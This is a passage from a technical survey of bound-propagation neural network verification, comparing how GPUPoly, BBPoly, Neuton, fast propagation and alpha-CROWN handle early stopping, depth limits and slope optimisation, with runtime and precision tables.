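Müller and colleagues did not run GPUPoly with the stability test switched off, so their speedups over CPU DeepPoly combine the effects of the hardware and of stopping early. The 2020 paper helps separate the two effects because it describes GPUPoly before the test was added. That version was already 35 to 170 times faster than CPU DeepPoly on six networks with up to 230,000 neurons, and it proved the same number of properties. All of that speedup came from graphics processors and better use of sparse matrices.

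The same paper also cut back-substitution short on ResNet18, with mean runtimes of 1,021 seconds for the PGD-trained network and 26 seconds for the DiffAI-trained one. Compared with these means, the 2021 medians are about 2.6 times faster for the PGD network and about 1,500 times faster for the DiffAI network. Comparing means with medians exaggerates the second figure if the runtimes have long tails, and other parts of the program may have changed. But general improvements to the code should have helped both networks, so the stability test is the most likely reason for most of the difference.

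More recent evidence comes from the Scepter experiments, in which Singh and colleagues ran several verifiers both with plain DeepPoly and with BoxPoly. BoxPoly is DeepPoly with interval bounds for neurons that interval analysis shows to be stable, and back-substitution for the rest. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per run, the three older systems that support both completed these numbers of networks out of 44:

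| System | Plain DeepPoly | BoxPoly |
|---|---|---|
| GPUPoly | 41 | 42 |
| auto_LiRPA | 41 | 42 |
| Neuton | 38 | 36 |

The extra network for GPUPoly was ResNet50, which has 2.94 million neurons, three times as many as the largest network that any of these systems completed with plain DeepPoly. Neuton, which translates general specifications of verifiers into tensor programs, completed two fewer networks with the test than without it. Skipping neurons reduces the arithmetic, but it doesn't guarantee that an implementation will run faster or use less memory.

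Part of the reason is that graphics processors are fastest when they receive a long sequence of operations fixed in advance. A stability test makes the next operation depend on numbers the processor has just computed. If the CPU chooses that operation, the graphics processor has to wait. Scepter runs plain DeepPoly without such interruptions, but for BoxPoly it has to make some decisions on the CPU. Its average speedup over GPUPoly is 6.57 for plain DeepPoly and 3.54 for BoxPoly, which suggests that GPUPoly benefits more from the stability test than Scepter does.

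Processing several images together also lets fewer neurons stop early. In the Scepter experiments, BoxPoly skips a neuron only if it is stable for every input region in the batch. A neuron that is stable for 31 images and unstable for the 32nd still needs back-substitution. GPUPoly avoids this problem by processing one image at a time.

### Finding stable neurons sooner

GPUPoly's repeated checks have the same weakness as convergence tests. They insert numeric bounds for the neurons reached so far, which miss any cancellation further back, as with the upper bound on x11. Suppose the constant in x11 were −4.8 instead of 1, and x11 fed a ReLU. The last candidate upper bound would be −0.3, so the neuron would be stable, but every earlier candidate would be positive. GPUPoly would therefore detect the stability only at the last step, too late to save any work.

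Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, address this with a second set of bounds. Before back-substitution, a forward pass gives every neuron a lower and an upper linear bound written directly in terms of the inputs. In the example network with lower lines of slope 0, the upper ones for x5 and x6 are:

x5 ≤ 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1

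x6 ≤ 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1

These forward bounds are faster to compute than back-substituted bounds but usually looser. They are often tight enough to show that a neuron is stable, in which case it needs no back-substitution.

For the remaining neurons, the method substitutes the forward bounds into the current expression at each step, which expresses it directly in terms of the input, and concretises it there. Kouvaros and colleagues call this fast propagation. If the result shows that the neuron is stable, the method stops back-substitution for that neuron. Otherwise, it discards the result and continues ordinary back-substitution from the layer it had reached.

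For the modified x11, the two kinds of check give these upper bounds:

| Neurons in the expression | Upper expression | With numeric bounds | With forward bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x9, x10 | x9 + x10 − 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| x7, x8 | x7 + 0.5·x8 − 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| x5, x6 | 1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 − 3.8 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| x3, x4 | 0.75·x3 + 0.25·x4 − 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| x1, x2 | x1 + 0.5·x2 − 1.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

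Fast propagation needs two substitutions instead of four to show that the neuron is stable. At the start, its bounds are no tighter than numeric bounds, because the forward bounds for x7 and x8 use different lines for x6. Two steps later, back-substitution has merged the x6 terms, and the forward bounds are applied to the merged expression. The method repeats the check at each step because a check that fails may succeed later, when the current expression accounts for more of the dependencies between neurons.

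The method preserves precision for the same reason as GPUPoly and under the same condition. Kouvaros and colleagues describe their 2025 paper as the first, to their knowledge, to use ReLU stability to speed up this kind of bound propagation, although GPUPoly had removed stable neurons in the middle of back-substitution four years earlier. Their paper adds the shortcut to the input and a rule for deciding when to take it.

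### When the extra check is worth its cost

Fast propagation is itself a matrix multiplication. Let sₖ be the number of neurons in layer k, with s₀ the number of inputs. Suppose that the verifier is bounding layer i and has reached layer j. The current coefficients form an sᵢ × sⱼ matrix and the forward bounds an sⱼ × s₀ matrix, so multiplying them costs

O(sᵢ·sⱼ·s₀).

If the check removes η neurons, the verifier avoids carrying η rows from layer j back to the input. This saves

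O(η·(sⱼ·sⱼ₋₁ + … + s₁·s₀)).

At each step, the rule decides whether to use fast propagation by comparing estimates of the computation it would save and the computation it would add. It estimates η in advance by concretising the current expressions with numeric bounds and counting the neurons this already proves stable.

When the network has few inputs, the check needs to remove far fewer neurons to reduce the total number of multiplications. Suppose each layer has 500 neurons and back-substitution has reached layer 5. With the 784 inputs of an MNIST image, removing one neuron saves 4 × 500 × 500 + 500 × 784 = 1,392,000 multiplications. The check itself requires 500 × 500 × 784 = 196 million, so it reduces the total only if it removes at least 141 of the 500 neurons. With three inputs, the check requires 750,000 multiplications and each neuron removed saves 1,001,500, so removing one neuron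 is enough.

| Inputs | Cost of the check | Saving per neuron removed | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 750,000 | 1,001,500 | 1 |
| 784 | 196,000,000 | 1,392,000 | 141 |
| 3,072 | 768,000,000 | 2,536,000 | 303 |

The last row corresponds to a colour image from CIFAR10, another standard set of small images, with every pixel value free to vary.

The threshold also falls with depth. For 784 inputs, it is 141 neurons when back-substitution has reached layer 5 and 39 when it has reached layer 20, because each neuron removed at layer 20 avoids back-substitution through more layers. At layer 1, the check can never reduce total computation, because only one multiplication remains and removing all 500 neurons would save exactly as much computation as the check requires.

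Some realistic verification problems have very few inputs. For example, when a verifier checks whether a classifier copes with changes in brightness, a handful of numbers determines how every pixel changes. The verifier can put an extra affine layer in front of the network to turn these numbers into an image. Kouvaros and colleagues tested their method only on problems of this kind, and they say that it suits low-dimensional inputs. Their results therefore can't be applied to robustness against independent changes in each pixel, which is the property that GPUPoly's experiments measured.

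If concretising with numeric bounds shows that η neurons are stable, the verifier can drop them without fast propagation, as GPUPoly does. The rule nevertheless counts the time saved by dropping them as a benefit of fast propagation. Fast propagation is worth its runtime only if it finds enough additional stable neurons, and the rule does not estimate how many it will find.

### Measured savings

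Kouvaros and colleagues compared their method with standard back-substitution on four networks. TinyYOLO, a small object detector with 14 layers, and the two ResNets faced changes in brightness. The fourth network, from the VNN-COMP benchmark "cifar biasfield", has eight layers and faced bias fields, which are smooth variations in brightness across an image. The table gives the change in runtime, so negative numbers mean that the new method was faster:

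| Network | ε = 10⁻² | ε = 10⁻³ | ε = 10⁻⁴ | ε = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyYOLO | not tested | −4.5% | −51.3% | −1.9% |
| cifar biasfield | +18.2% | −16.0% | −4.2% | 0% |
| ResNet18 | −2.3% | −16.2% | −37.9% | −38.6% |
| ResNet34 | −1.4% | −5.1% | −23.9% | −35.4% |

On the two smaller networks, the gain peaks at an intermediate ε, where many neurons are stable but the forward pass is too loose to prove it. The gain nearly disappears on either side. When ε is large, the bounds are wide and most unstable neurons stay unstable all the way to the input, so the checks add work but rarely allow an early stop. When ε is small, the forward pass already proves most neurons stable, so back-substitution starts with few rows and the checks have almost nothing to remove.

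The ResNets still show large gains at the smallest ε. Kouvaros and colleagues attribute this to their size and depth, which loosen the forward bounds, so more stable neurons are found only by the later checks. At some still smaller ε, the forward pass should find these neurons in the ResNets too, but the smallest ε tested was 10⁻⁵.

Without the rule that uses η to decide when fast propagation is worth the computation, the method ran it at every step. Its largest gain on ResNet18 then fell from 38.6% to 9.2%, and it was slightly slower than standard back-substitution on ResNet34 at every ε. But estimating η also takes time. With the rule, the method was 18.2% slower than standard back-substitution on cifar biasfield at ε = 10⁻², compared with 10.2% slower without it.

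The comparison leaves out GPUPoly's checks, which take less computation. The baseline is back-substitution as the original papers describe it, which never stops refining a neuron partway through, so some of the 38.6% might be achievable without fast propagation.

Kouvaros and colleagues also built the method into Venus, a complete verifier that splits undecided problems into cases. On cifar biasfield, the method cut total runtime by 16.5% at ε = 10⁻³ and made little difference at the other three perturbation sizes. On ResNet18, total runtime rose by 1.3% at ε = 10⁻² and fell by 4.7%, 19.4% and 25.2% at 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. These ResNet18 figures are calculated from the paper's runtimes, which do not match its printed percentages. The paper prints a reduction of 27.3% at 10⁻⁵.

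Timeouts explain why some of these gains are smaller than those for single passes. A problem that times out takes equally long with either method, and all 50 ResNet18 problems timed out at ε = 10⁻², as did 16 of the 50 at ε = 10⁻³. The paper lists one count of proved and timed-out problems for both methods at each setting, so faster back-substitution reduced runtime in these runs but did not prove any more problems.

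## What is lost by stopping after a fixed number of layers, and on which networks?

A depth limit stops every back-substitution after p layers, even if the bound is still improving. Some bounds improve only when back-substitution reaches the input layer, so DeepPoly can lose proofs under the limit. On some networks it loses none, even with p = 0, while on others it has to substitute back through every layer to avoid losing any.

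Both the original DeepPoly paper and GPUPoly suggest such a limit, as Zhong and colleagues point out.

With p = 0, the verifier bounds each affine node using only the numeric bounds of the layer before it, which is interval arithmetic. When p is large enough for back-substitution from every neuron to reach the input, the method is ordinary DeepPoly. If p counts affine and ReLU layers separately, only even values are useful, because a ReLU step never tightens a candidate bound. For example, p = 5 gives the same bounds as p = 4 and takes slightly longer.

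### How much work a depth limit saves

Full back-substitution takes n(n − 1)/2 matrix products in a network with n affine layers, hence its cost of O(n²·N³).

Suppose the limit allows q affine layers, so that p = 2q. No layer then needs more than q products, and the total is

q·n − q(q + 1)/2.

For a fixed q, this grows in proportion to n, so the runtime falls to O(n·N³). With p = 0 there are no matrix products, and the runtime is O(n·N²).

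The saving grows with the number of layers. With q = 2, a ten-layer network needs 17 products instead of 45, a reduction by a factor of 2.6. A 34-layer network needs 65 instead of 561, a reduction by a factor of 8.6.

### Why stopping early loosens the bounds

A depth limit can lose precision even in a network with no unstable neurons, where full back-substitution is exact. Take a = x1 + x2 + 2 and b = x1 − x2 + 2, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Both a and b lie in [0, 4], so their ReLUs are stable and leave them unchanged. The difference a − b equals 2·x2, which lies in [−2, 2]. A verifier that stops before rewriting a and b in terms of the inputs treats a and b as independent and gets [−4, 4].

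In a deeper network this happens repeatedly. Let Wₖ be the weight matrix of layer k, and let rₖ list half the width of each neuron's interval in that layer. If every ReLU passes its input on unchanged, full back-substitution gives

rₖ = |Wₖ·Wₖ₋₁ ⋯ W₁|·r₀,

where the bars replace each entry of the matrix by its absolute value. A limit of q affine layers gives

rₖ = |Wₖ·Wₖ₋₁ ⋯ Wₖ₋q|·rₖ₋q₋₁

for every layer that cannot reach the input. Positive and negative weights can cancel inside the bars. They cannot cancel across the point where back-substitution stopped, because rₖ₋q₋₁ contains only widths.

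A rough calculation shows how fast the loss can build up. Suppose a network has 12 layers of 100 neurons, and its weights all have the same size but random signs. At each cut, the verifier adds up the contributions of 100 neurons as if they all pushed the same way, which gives 100 times a single contribution. With random signs the sum would be only about √100 = 10 times a single contribution. Each cut therefore makes the final intervals about ten times too wide, and there are 12/(q + 1) − 1 cuts between the output and the input:

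| Affine layers allowed (q) | Matrix products | Output width compared with full back-substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100,000,000,000 times |
| 1 | 11 | 100,000 times |
| 2 | 21 | 1,000 times |
| 3 | 30 | 100 times |
| 5 | 45 | 10 times |
| 11 (no limit) | 66 | the same |

Back-substitution through the first affine layer narrows the output interval by a factor of a million, through the second by a hundred, and through the third by ten. The gains diminish sharply, but with q = 3 the intervals are still 100 times wider than with full back-substitution. Because the widths in this network are proportional to ε, the verifier could prove robustness only for perturbations about 100 times smaller.

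The table does not predict results for real networks, because trained weights are not random and unstable neurons add relaxation error at every ReLU step, which makes distant layers less useful. But it does show that a shrinking gain per layer is a poor indicator of how much precision is still missing, and that a depth limit can still reduce precision when ε is small.

### The sweep over 32 networks

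The best evidence on real networks comes from the 2025 paper on Neuton. In ConstraintFlow's specification of DeepPoly, the function that decides when to stop back-substitution always returns "false". Singh and colleagues replaced it with one that stops after p iterations, called the resulting verifiers DeepPolyₚ, and ran them with p from 0 to the length of the network.

The 32 networks classify MNIST or CIFAR10 images. Seventeen had standard training, eight had PGD training and seven had DiffAI training. Eighteen are fully connected, 13 are convolutional and one is residual, meaning it has connections that skip layers.

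The saturation depth, the smallest p that matches the precision of full back-substitution, ranged from 0 to the full depth of the network. On networks that saturated early, stopping at that depth made the analysis up to 139 times faster.

A 139-fold speedup is far more than we would expect from the counts of matrix products. The deepest of the 32 networks has ten layers. If they were all the same size, going back through one affine layer instead of all of them would cut the number of products from 45 to 9, a factor of five. The factor can be larger for convolutional networks, whose layers vary greatly in size, but a factor of 139 probably means that the network needed little or no back-substitution.

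Neuton's runtimes for other verifiers support this reading. Interval analysis does roughly the same work as DeepPoly₀, so the ratio between its runtime and DeepPoly's is a rough ceiling on what any depth limit could save. For the six networks that the paper treats as representative, the runtimes in seconds per batch of images were:

| Network | Training | ε | Interval analysis | Full DeepPoly | Ratio |
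|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×500 | PGD | 0.005 | 0.41 | 25.9 | 63 |
| MNIST 4×1024 | standard | 0.004 | 0.21 | 8.54 | 41 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | DiffAI | 0.1 | 0.07 | 2.91 | 42 |
| CIFAR10 6×500 | standard | 0.00004 | 0.27 | 47.2 | 175 |
| CIFAR10 ConvMed | PGD | 0.0005 | 0.07 | 2.58 | 37 |
| CIFAR10 ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.002 | 0.13 | 52.3 | 402 |

Across all 32 networks, the ratio ranges from 11 to 402 and reaches 139 on only five, so most of the networks could not have become 139 times faster at any depth limit. For networks that saturate at full depth, any limit that saves time also reduces precision.

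The sweep also leaves out the networks where a limit would matter most. Thirteen of the 32 networks have only three layers, so a limit could skip few layers. All 32 are much shallower than the 18- and 34-layer ResNets, where full back-substitution takes the most work.

### What "no loss" means

If precision is measured as the fraction of properties verified, a depth limit causes no loss as long as every verdict stays the same, although the bounds may be looser. The saturation depth therefore depends on the properties as well as the network.

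In the small example network, the upper bound on x11 is 7 with p = 0, 6 with p = 2 and 5.5 with p = 4. Four properties, all of them true, give three different saturation depths:

| Property | Smallest p that proves it | Saturation depth |
|---|---|---|
| x11 < 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| x11 < 6.5 | 2 | 2 |
| x11 < 5.8 | 4 | 4 |
| x11 < 5.2 | none | 0 |

In the last row, DeepPoly cannot prove x11 < 5.2 at any depth, so a limit of 0 matches full back-substitution only because both fail. A saturation depth of 0 can therefore mean either that the properties are easy enough for interval arithmetic or that DeepPoly cannot prove them at all.

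Whether a depth limit can lose proofs on a real network can depend on ε. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues on ConvSuper, a large convolutional MNIST network, DeepPoly proved 96 images robust at ε = 0.12 and none at ε = 0.18, so no depth limit could have lost a proof at the larger ε.

The Neuton sweep used one ε per network, so it gives the saturation depth only at that ε. The same p may not be enough for that network at another ε.

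### Does the training method predict the saturation depth?

In the Neuton paper, Singh and colleagues report that the effect of p on precision in the six representative networks depends on training. Precision keeps rising with p under standard training, rises for the first few values of p and then levels off under PGD training, and does not rise under certified training such as DiffAI. They also report that convolutional and fully connected networks behave alike. But in the appendix that covers all 32 networks, they write that the saturation depth "cannot be predicted from the training regime".

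The appendix deserves more weight because the six representative networks include only two for each training method, and two networks can easily agree by chance. Both statements could still be true if training shifts the typical saturation depth, but with too many exceptions to help choose p for a particular network.

A plausible reason for early saturation on DiffAI-trained networks is that training on a verifier's bounds favours weights for which quickly computed bounds are already tight. In the notation above, the products of these weights change little when the bars go around each matrix separately. PGD training never computes such bounds, so there is no comparable reason to expect deep back-substitution to be unnecessary on PGD-trained networks.

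Comparing training methods is harder still because ε also varied between them. The CIFAR10 networks with standard training were tested at ε = 0.00004, those with PGD training at 0.0005, and those with DiffAI training at 0.002 or 0.004, which is 50 to 100 times the value for standard training. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest ε is about a hundredth of the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image. Since the saturation depth depends on ε, a difference between training methods in this data could come from the training, from ε or from both.

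The training method is therefore a poor basis for setting p, and it is safer to measure the network's own saturation depth on trial data.

If the plateau on PGD networks is common, though, a depth limit could save time where the stability test of Müller and colleagues hardly does, because a depth limit doesn't need stable neurons. On DiffAI networks, the stability test already removes most of the work without loosening the final bounds, so a depth limit has much less to save.

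### Jumping over blocks of layers

A plain depth limit stops back-substitution after a few layers, so the expression can't benefit from cancellations nearer the input. BBPoly, which Zhong and colleagues built on the CPU version of DeepPoly in 2021, tries to reach earlier layers in the same number of steps.

BBPoly divides the network into blocks, usually of three affine layers each. When it analyses the last layer of a block, it back-substitutes to the start of the block and stores the resulting linear bounds as the block summary. When a later layer's back-substitution reaches the end of that block, BBPoly uses the summary to move to the start of the block in one step.

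In the small example, the first block runs from the inputs to x7 and x8. With lower lines of slope 1, its summary is

2·x1 ≤ x7 ≤ x1 + 2

0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1 ≤ x8 ≤ −0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.

Using this summary loosens the upper bound on x11 from 5.5 to 6, because the stored bounds on x7 and x8 use different lines for x6.

Summaries alone reduce the number of steps only by a constant factor, so the running time remains O(n²·N³). BBPoly can therefore add a step limit τ, which reduces the running time to O(n·N³). A jump over a whole block counts as one step, so τ = 4 can reach much further back than four steps of ordinary DeepPoly. The limit does not apply to the last layer of each block until back-substitution reaches the start of the block, because BBPoly would otherwise have no summary to store.

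In a second version, each summary expresses the end of a block in terms of the network's inputs. BBPoly builds it by back-substituting to the start of the block and then inserting the previous block's summary. For later layers, it back-substitutes to the start of the layer's own block and then uses the previous block's summary to reach the input in one step. If blocks have at most ℓ layers, each layer needs at most ℓ + 1 steps, so the running time is again O(n·N³), but every expression reaches the input.

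Summaries also save memory, because once BBPoly has summarised a block, it can delete the linear bounds of the layers inside. On one ResNet18 image, the version with summaries over the input used at most 11.4 GB, compared with 20.6 GB for DeepPoly.

Zhong and colleagues justify the step limit with measurements of average output width on eight networks with six or nine layers, where the gains shrank as steps were added. The random-weight calculation gives the same pattern for a network in which stopping early would make most proofs fail. Average widths therefore do not show how many proofs a limit loses, and the researchers did not count lost proofs in this test.

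### The four-step limit on residual networks

The step limit got its main trial on three networks with 18 or 34 layers and up to 967,000 neurons, all trained with DiffAI. The perturbation size was ε = 8/255. Zhong and colleagues compared block summaries with a four-step limit against summaries over the input, which need no limit:

| Network | Images tested | Proved with four steps | Proved with input summaries | Seconds per image, four steps | Seconds per image, input summaries |
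|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipNet18 | 41 | 35 | 36 | 4,027 | 1,743 |
| ResNet18 | 46 | 29 | 29 | 3,212 | 984 |
| ResNet34 | 39 | 21 | 22 | 2,505 | 1,297 |

The input summaries verified at least as many images as the four-step version on every network. They took 43% as long on SkipNet18, 31% on ResNet18 and 52% on ResNet34. On these three networks, a rougher calculation that went all the way to the input was therefore better than a more careful one that stopped after four steps.

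We don't know how many proofs were lost by using the four-step limit instead of full back-substitution, because DeepPoly did not finish any image within three hours. The loss is at most 6 proofs on SkipNet18, 17 on ResNet18 and 18 on ResNet34, since those are the numbers of images left unproved. On SkipNet18 and ResNet34, at least one image that could be proved with input summaries was not proved with the four-step limit.

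The time savings are clearer. On ResNet18, the four-step version averaged 54 minutes per image, compared with 41 hours for DeepPoly. On a single image at the smaller ε of 0.002, DeepPoly took about 29 hours and the input summaries took 22 minutes, which is 79 times faster.

These savings matter less now than they did in 2021, because GPUPoly typically analyses the DiffAI-trained ResNet18 in milliseconds without a depth limit. There is therefore little reason to accept a loss of precision on such networks. GPUPoly still takes minutes per image on the PGD-trained version, but BBPoly's experiments include no PGD-trained residual networks.

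### How the loss varies with the network and ε

BBPoly's results on smaller networks don't show how a step limit affects precision, because Zhong and colleagues switched the limit off for all the fully connected and convolutional networks in their comparison with DeepPoly. On the MNIST 9×200 network at ε = 0.01, for example, BBPoly proved 18 images robust and DeepPoly proved 67, but the lost proofs come from BBPoly's summaries.

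The results are still informative about shortcuts in general, because DeepPoly finished on these networks and the loss can be counted. The table shows each network at the ε where block summaries lost the most proofs (on MNIST ConvBig, ε = 0.12 ties with 0.1):

| Network | ε | Proved by DeepPoly | Proved with block summaries | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 9×200 | 0.01 | 67 | 18 | 12% |
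| MNIST 6×500 | 0.025 | 71 | 58 | 24% |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.1 | 94 | 93 | 45% |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 0.16 | 28 | 10 | 43% |
| CIFAR10 6×500 | 0.0008 | 52 | 46 | 35% |
| CIFAR10 ConvBig | 0.004 | 46 | 42 | 54% |

Stopping after a fixed number of layers lost one proof on MNIST ConvBig and 49 on MNIST 9×200. It saved the least time on the network where it lost the most proofs, so the precision lost for a given time saving depends on the network.

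On a single network, the loss tends to be largest at intermediate ε. As ε rose from 0.005 to 0.03 on MNIST 9×200, block summaries lost 18, 49, 26, 7, 3 and 2 proofs. When ε is small, many proofs succeed by a wide margin, so they survive somewhat looser bounds. At intermediate ε, many succeed by only a narrow margin, and slightly looser bounds break them. When ε is large, DeepPoly proves few images, so there are few proofs to lose.

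A depth limit should show the same pattern, because it also loosens bounds. If so, a trial at a very small or very large ε will make the limit look safer than it is.

Block size also affects precision. On MNIST 9×200 at ε = 0.01, BBPoly proved 18, 29 and 37 images with blocks of three, four and five affine layers, taking 3.17, 3.17 and 3.05 seconds per image. Larger blocks mean fewer jumps, and here they improved precision without taking longer. Zhong and colleagues used blocks of three in their main experiments, so part of the precision loss on this network was avoidable.

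### Other ways to shorten the backward pass

ReuseCert applies an idea close to BBPoly's input summaries inside Neuton. DeepPoly normally discards the expressions it builds during back-substitution, but ReuseCert keeps them in terms of the inputs and reuses them for later layers. With ten images per batch, it was faster than DeepPoly on 28 of the 32 networks in Singh and colleagues' runs. Its geometric mean runtime was 1.57 seconds, compared with 2.75 for DeepPoly. On MNIST ConvBig, it took 6.7 seconds, compared with 34.5 for DeepPoly. ReuseCert came close to DeepPoly's precision on four of the six representative networks, but it can lose precision for the same reason as BBPoly.

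SkipPoly keeps DeepPoly's precision by skipping only ReLU layers. It takes fewer steps than DeepPoly, but each step requires more computation. As a result, it tends to be faster on fully connected networks but can be slower on large convolutional ones. On MNIST ConvSuper, SkipPoly exceeded the 200-second limit on a batch that DeepPoly finished in about 70 seconds.

A verifier can also limit which layers use back-substitution. CROWN-IBP, developed for certified training, uses interval arithmetic for the hidden layers and back-substitutes only from the output layer, all the way to the input. This needs n − 1 matrix products, so the amount of computation also grows in proportion to n, and the products are small because the output layer has few neurons. In Neuton, CROWN-IBP had a geometric mean runtime of 0.52 seconds over the 32 networks, compared with 7.58 seconds for DeepPoly.

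Singh and colleagues found CROWN-IBP far less precise than DeepPoly on most of the networks. CROWN-IBP bounds the hidden neurons with interval arithmetic, which makes their ReLU relaxations loose, and back-substituting from the output through every layer cannot tighten them.

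## When should repeated refinement of the relaxation stop?

Back-substitution ends at the input layer at the latest, and running DeepPoly again gives the same bounds. As Wang and colleagues note, more running time cannot improve them. To tighten the bounds, a verifier has to change the relaxation and recompute them. It can repeat this indefinitely, so it needs a stopping rule.

A verifier can stop when it has proved the property, when the last round changed no bound, when the bound is improving by less than some tolerance, or when it has used up a fixed budget. The last three leave the property undecided, and a bound that has stopped improving may still be far from the best one the method could reach.

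### Slope optimisation

DeepPoly's area rule sets each lower slope λ to 0 or 1 regardless of the property to be proved. Xu and colleagues' method, α-CROWN, instead adjusts the slopes to suit the property. It computes the output's lower bound with the current slopes, calculates how the bound would change with each slope, and moves every slope a small step in the direction that raises the bound. It resets any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end of that range.

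Suppose we want to prove that x7 in the example network is always greater than x1 − 0.15. If x5 and x6 both have lower lines of slope λ, then

x7 − x1 ≥ λ(x1 + x2) + λ(x1 − x2) − x1 = (2λ − 1)·x1.

Since x1 lies between −1 and 1, a slope of λ gives a lower bound of −|2λ − 1|. DeepPoly's two slopes, 0 and 1, both give −1, which is too low for a proof. A slope of 0.5 gives 0, the true minimum.

The gradient with respect to each slope is 1 below 0.5 and −1 above it. Starting from 0, the result depends on the size of the steps:

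| Step | Slope, steps of 0.3 | Lower bound | Slope, each step half the last | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.45 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.525 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4875 | −0.025 |

Every number in the table is a valid lower bound because all the slopes lie between 0 and 1. But a gradient step can make the bound worse, as the third step of 0.3 does, so a verifier should keep the best bound it has found instead of the last one.

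With steps of 0.3, the slopes jump back and forth across 0.5 and the bound never rises above −0.2. A convergence test would eventually stop the optimiser, and the result would be "unknown". With shrinking steps, the bound reaches −0.1 on the second step, which proves the property.

Shrinking steps can also make the optimiser stall. If the first step is 0.1 and each later one is half the size of the last, the slopes never reach 0.2 and the bound never reaches −0.6. The improvements shrink just as they would near the best slopes, although most of the possible gain remains.

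### How good can the slopes get?

Wang and colleagues prove that, if the bounds on the hidden neurons stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program (LP) that uses the upper line and both lower lines of every unstable ReLU at once. Slope optimisation therefore cannot give a tighter bound than this LP. In the example, the LP can add half of x5 ≥ 0 to half of x5 ≥ x3 to get x5 ≥ 0.5·x3, the line of slope 0.5.

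Solving the LP would show how much further a stalled optimiser could tighten the bounds. But Xu and colleagues report that their gradient method can be one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving an LP, so running the LP as a routine check would take longer than the optimisation itself.

The verifier can also optimise the slopes it uses to bound the hidden neurons. This narrows the neurons' intervals and tightens their ReLU relaxations, so the output bound can become tighter than the bound from an LP built on the original intervals. Xu and colleagues plot one such bound over 200 iterations. It starts far below the original LP bound and quickly overtakes it. A new LP built from the improved intervals gave a slightly tighter bound than the optimiser had reached, so the optimiser had not found the best slopes even for its own final relaxation.

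Optimising all the slopes together is a non-convex problem, so gradient steps can stop at a local optimum even when very different slopes would give tighter bounds. The problem also has many variables, on the order of L²d² for a network with L layers of d neurons if each hidden neuron has its own set of slopes. Wang and colleagues reduce this to about L²d by letting neurons in the same layer share a set, which saves memory but can loosen the bounds.

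Even optimal slopes leave some bounds loose. The upper bound of 3 on x7 comes from the upper lines of x5 and x6, which have no free slope. The true maximum is 2, but slope optimisation cannot prove that x7 is below 2.5, however long it runs.

### What does a short optimisation gain?

Xu and colleagues tested the value of slope optimisation inside a complete verifier. They allowed 100 gradient steps on the original problem and 10 on each part after a split, stopping early if the property was proved or the bound did not improve. The table gives the average time per problem on three CIFAR10 networks, with a limit of 3,600 seconds:

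| Problems | Seconds without slope optimisation | Seconds with it |
|---|---|---|
| Base network, easy | 587 | 12 |
| Base network, medium | 1,470 | 42 |
| Base network, hard | 3,014 | 634 |
| Wide network | 3,457 | 375 |
| Deep network | 2,999 | 82 |

The optimised version was 5 to 50 times faster, even though it spent more time on each bound. The speedup on the Wide network would probably have been larger without the time limit, because the unoptimised version averaged 3,457 seconds per problem, so most problems came close to the limit or reached it.

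The experiment compares a short optimisation with none. It shows that the first few steps are well worth taking, but not whether 10 steps per part are better than 5 or 50.

### Current stopping settings

α,β-CROWN, the complete verifier that grew out of this work, now allows more steps by default. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, which documents the verifier's settings for the 2026 version of MATLAB, gives a default of 100 iterations before splitting and 50 for each round of bounds during splitting. auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* describes the corresponding settings of the library that computes the bounds:

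| Setting | α,β-CROWN in MATLAB | auto_LiRPA |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | 10 iterations | 10 iterations |
| When it starts saving the best bounds | after half the iterations | after half the iterations |
| First step size for the slopes | 0.1 before splitting, 0.01 during it | 0.5 |
| Step size after each iteration | multiplied by 0.98 | multiplied by 0.98 |

The default rule thus combines a fixed budget with a convergence test. Neither list of options includes a tolerance, so any improvement, however small, seems to count.

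A verifier can avoid some work by saving the best bounds only in the second half of the run, on the assumption that later bounds are usually better. It can miss a good bound if the slopes reach their best values early and then get worse.

By default, auto_LiRPA does not stop refining when it finds a proof, because its stopping function always returns "false". To stop there, the user has to supply a different function. The choice of function matters when a property has several parts, like the output differences in a robustness proof. If three differences have lower bounds of 3, 2 and −1, a check on their sum or mean would pass even though the third part is unproved. Since every part must be proved, the right choice is the library's function that checks the smallest bound.

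The shrinking steps also limit how far the slopes can move. After 100 iterations, the step size has fallen to 13% of its initial value. With Adam, auto_LiRPA's default optimiser, one step usually moves a slope by at most about the step size. If the step size starts at 0.01, the 50 iterations during splitting can therefore move a slope by roughly 0.32 in total. Even unlimited iterations could move it by only about 0.5, so a slope that starts at 0 would never reach 1. This matters less when the starting slopes are already good, but raising the iteration limit alone may achieve little. MathWorks advises users who add iterations to shrink the steps more slowly, for instance with a decay factor of 0.99.

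Developers also adjust the iteration limits to suit the problem. For ACAS Xu, a benchmark of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, MathWorks reproduces a configuration from α,β-CROWN's developers that sets both limits to 10. This configuration computes bounds mainly with plain CROWN, which is much like DeepPoly and does not optimise slopes, so the low limits may have little effect on this benchmark.

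### Shifting a bound that is too loose everywhere

The upper bound on x7 is loose because the upper lines for x5 and x6 are never exact on the same input, not because of the slopes. *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (Zelazny, Wu and colleagues, 2022) analyses an example that contains the same neuron. The line for x5 is exact only when x3 is −2 or 2, and the line for x6 is exact only when x4 is −2 or 2. But x4 must be 0 whenever x3 is −2 or 2, so the sum of the two lines, x1 + 2, is always too high.

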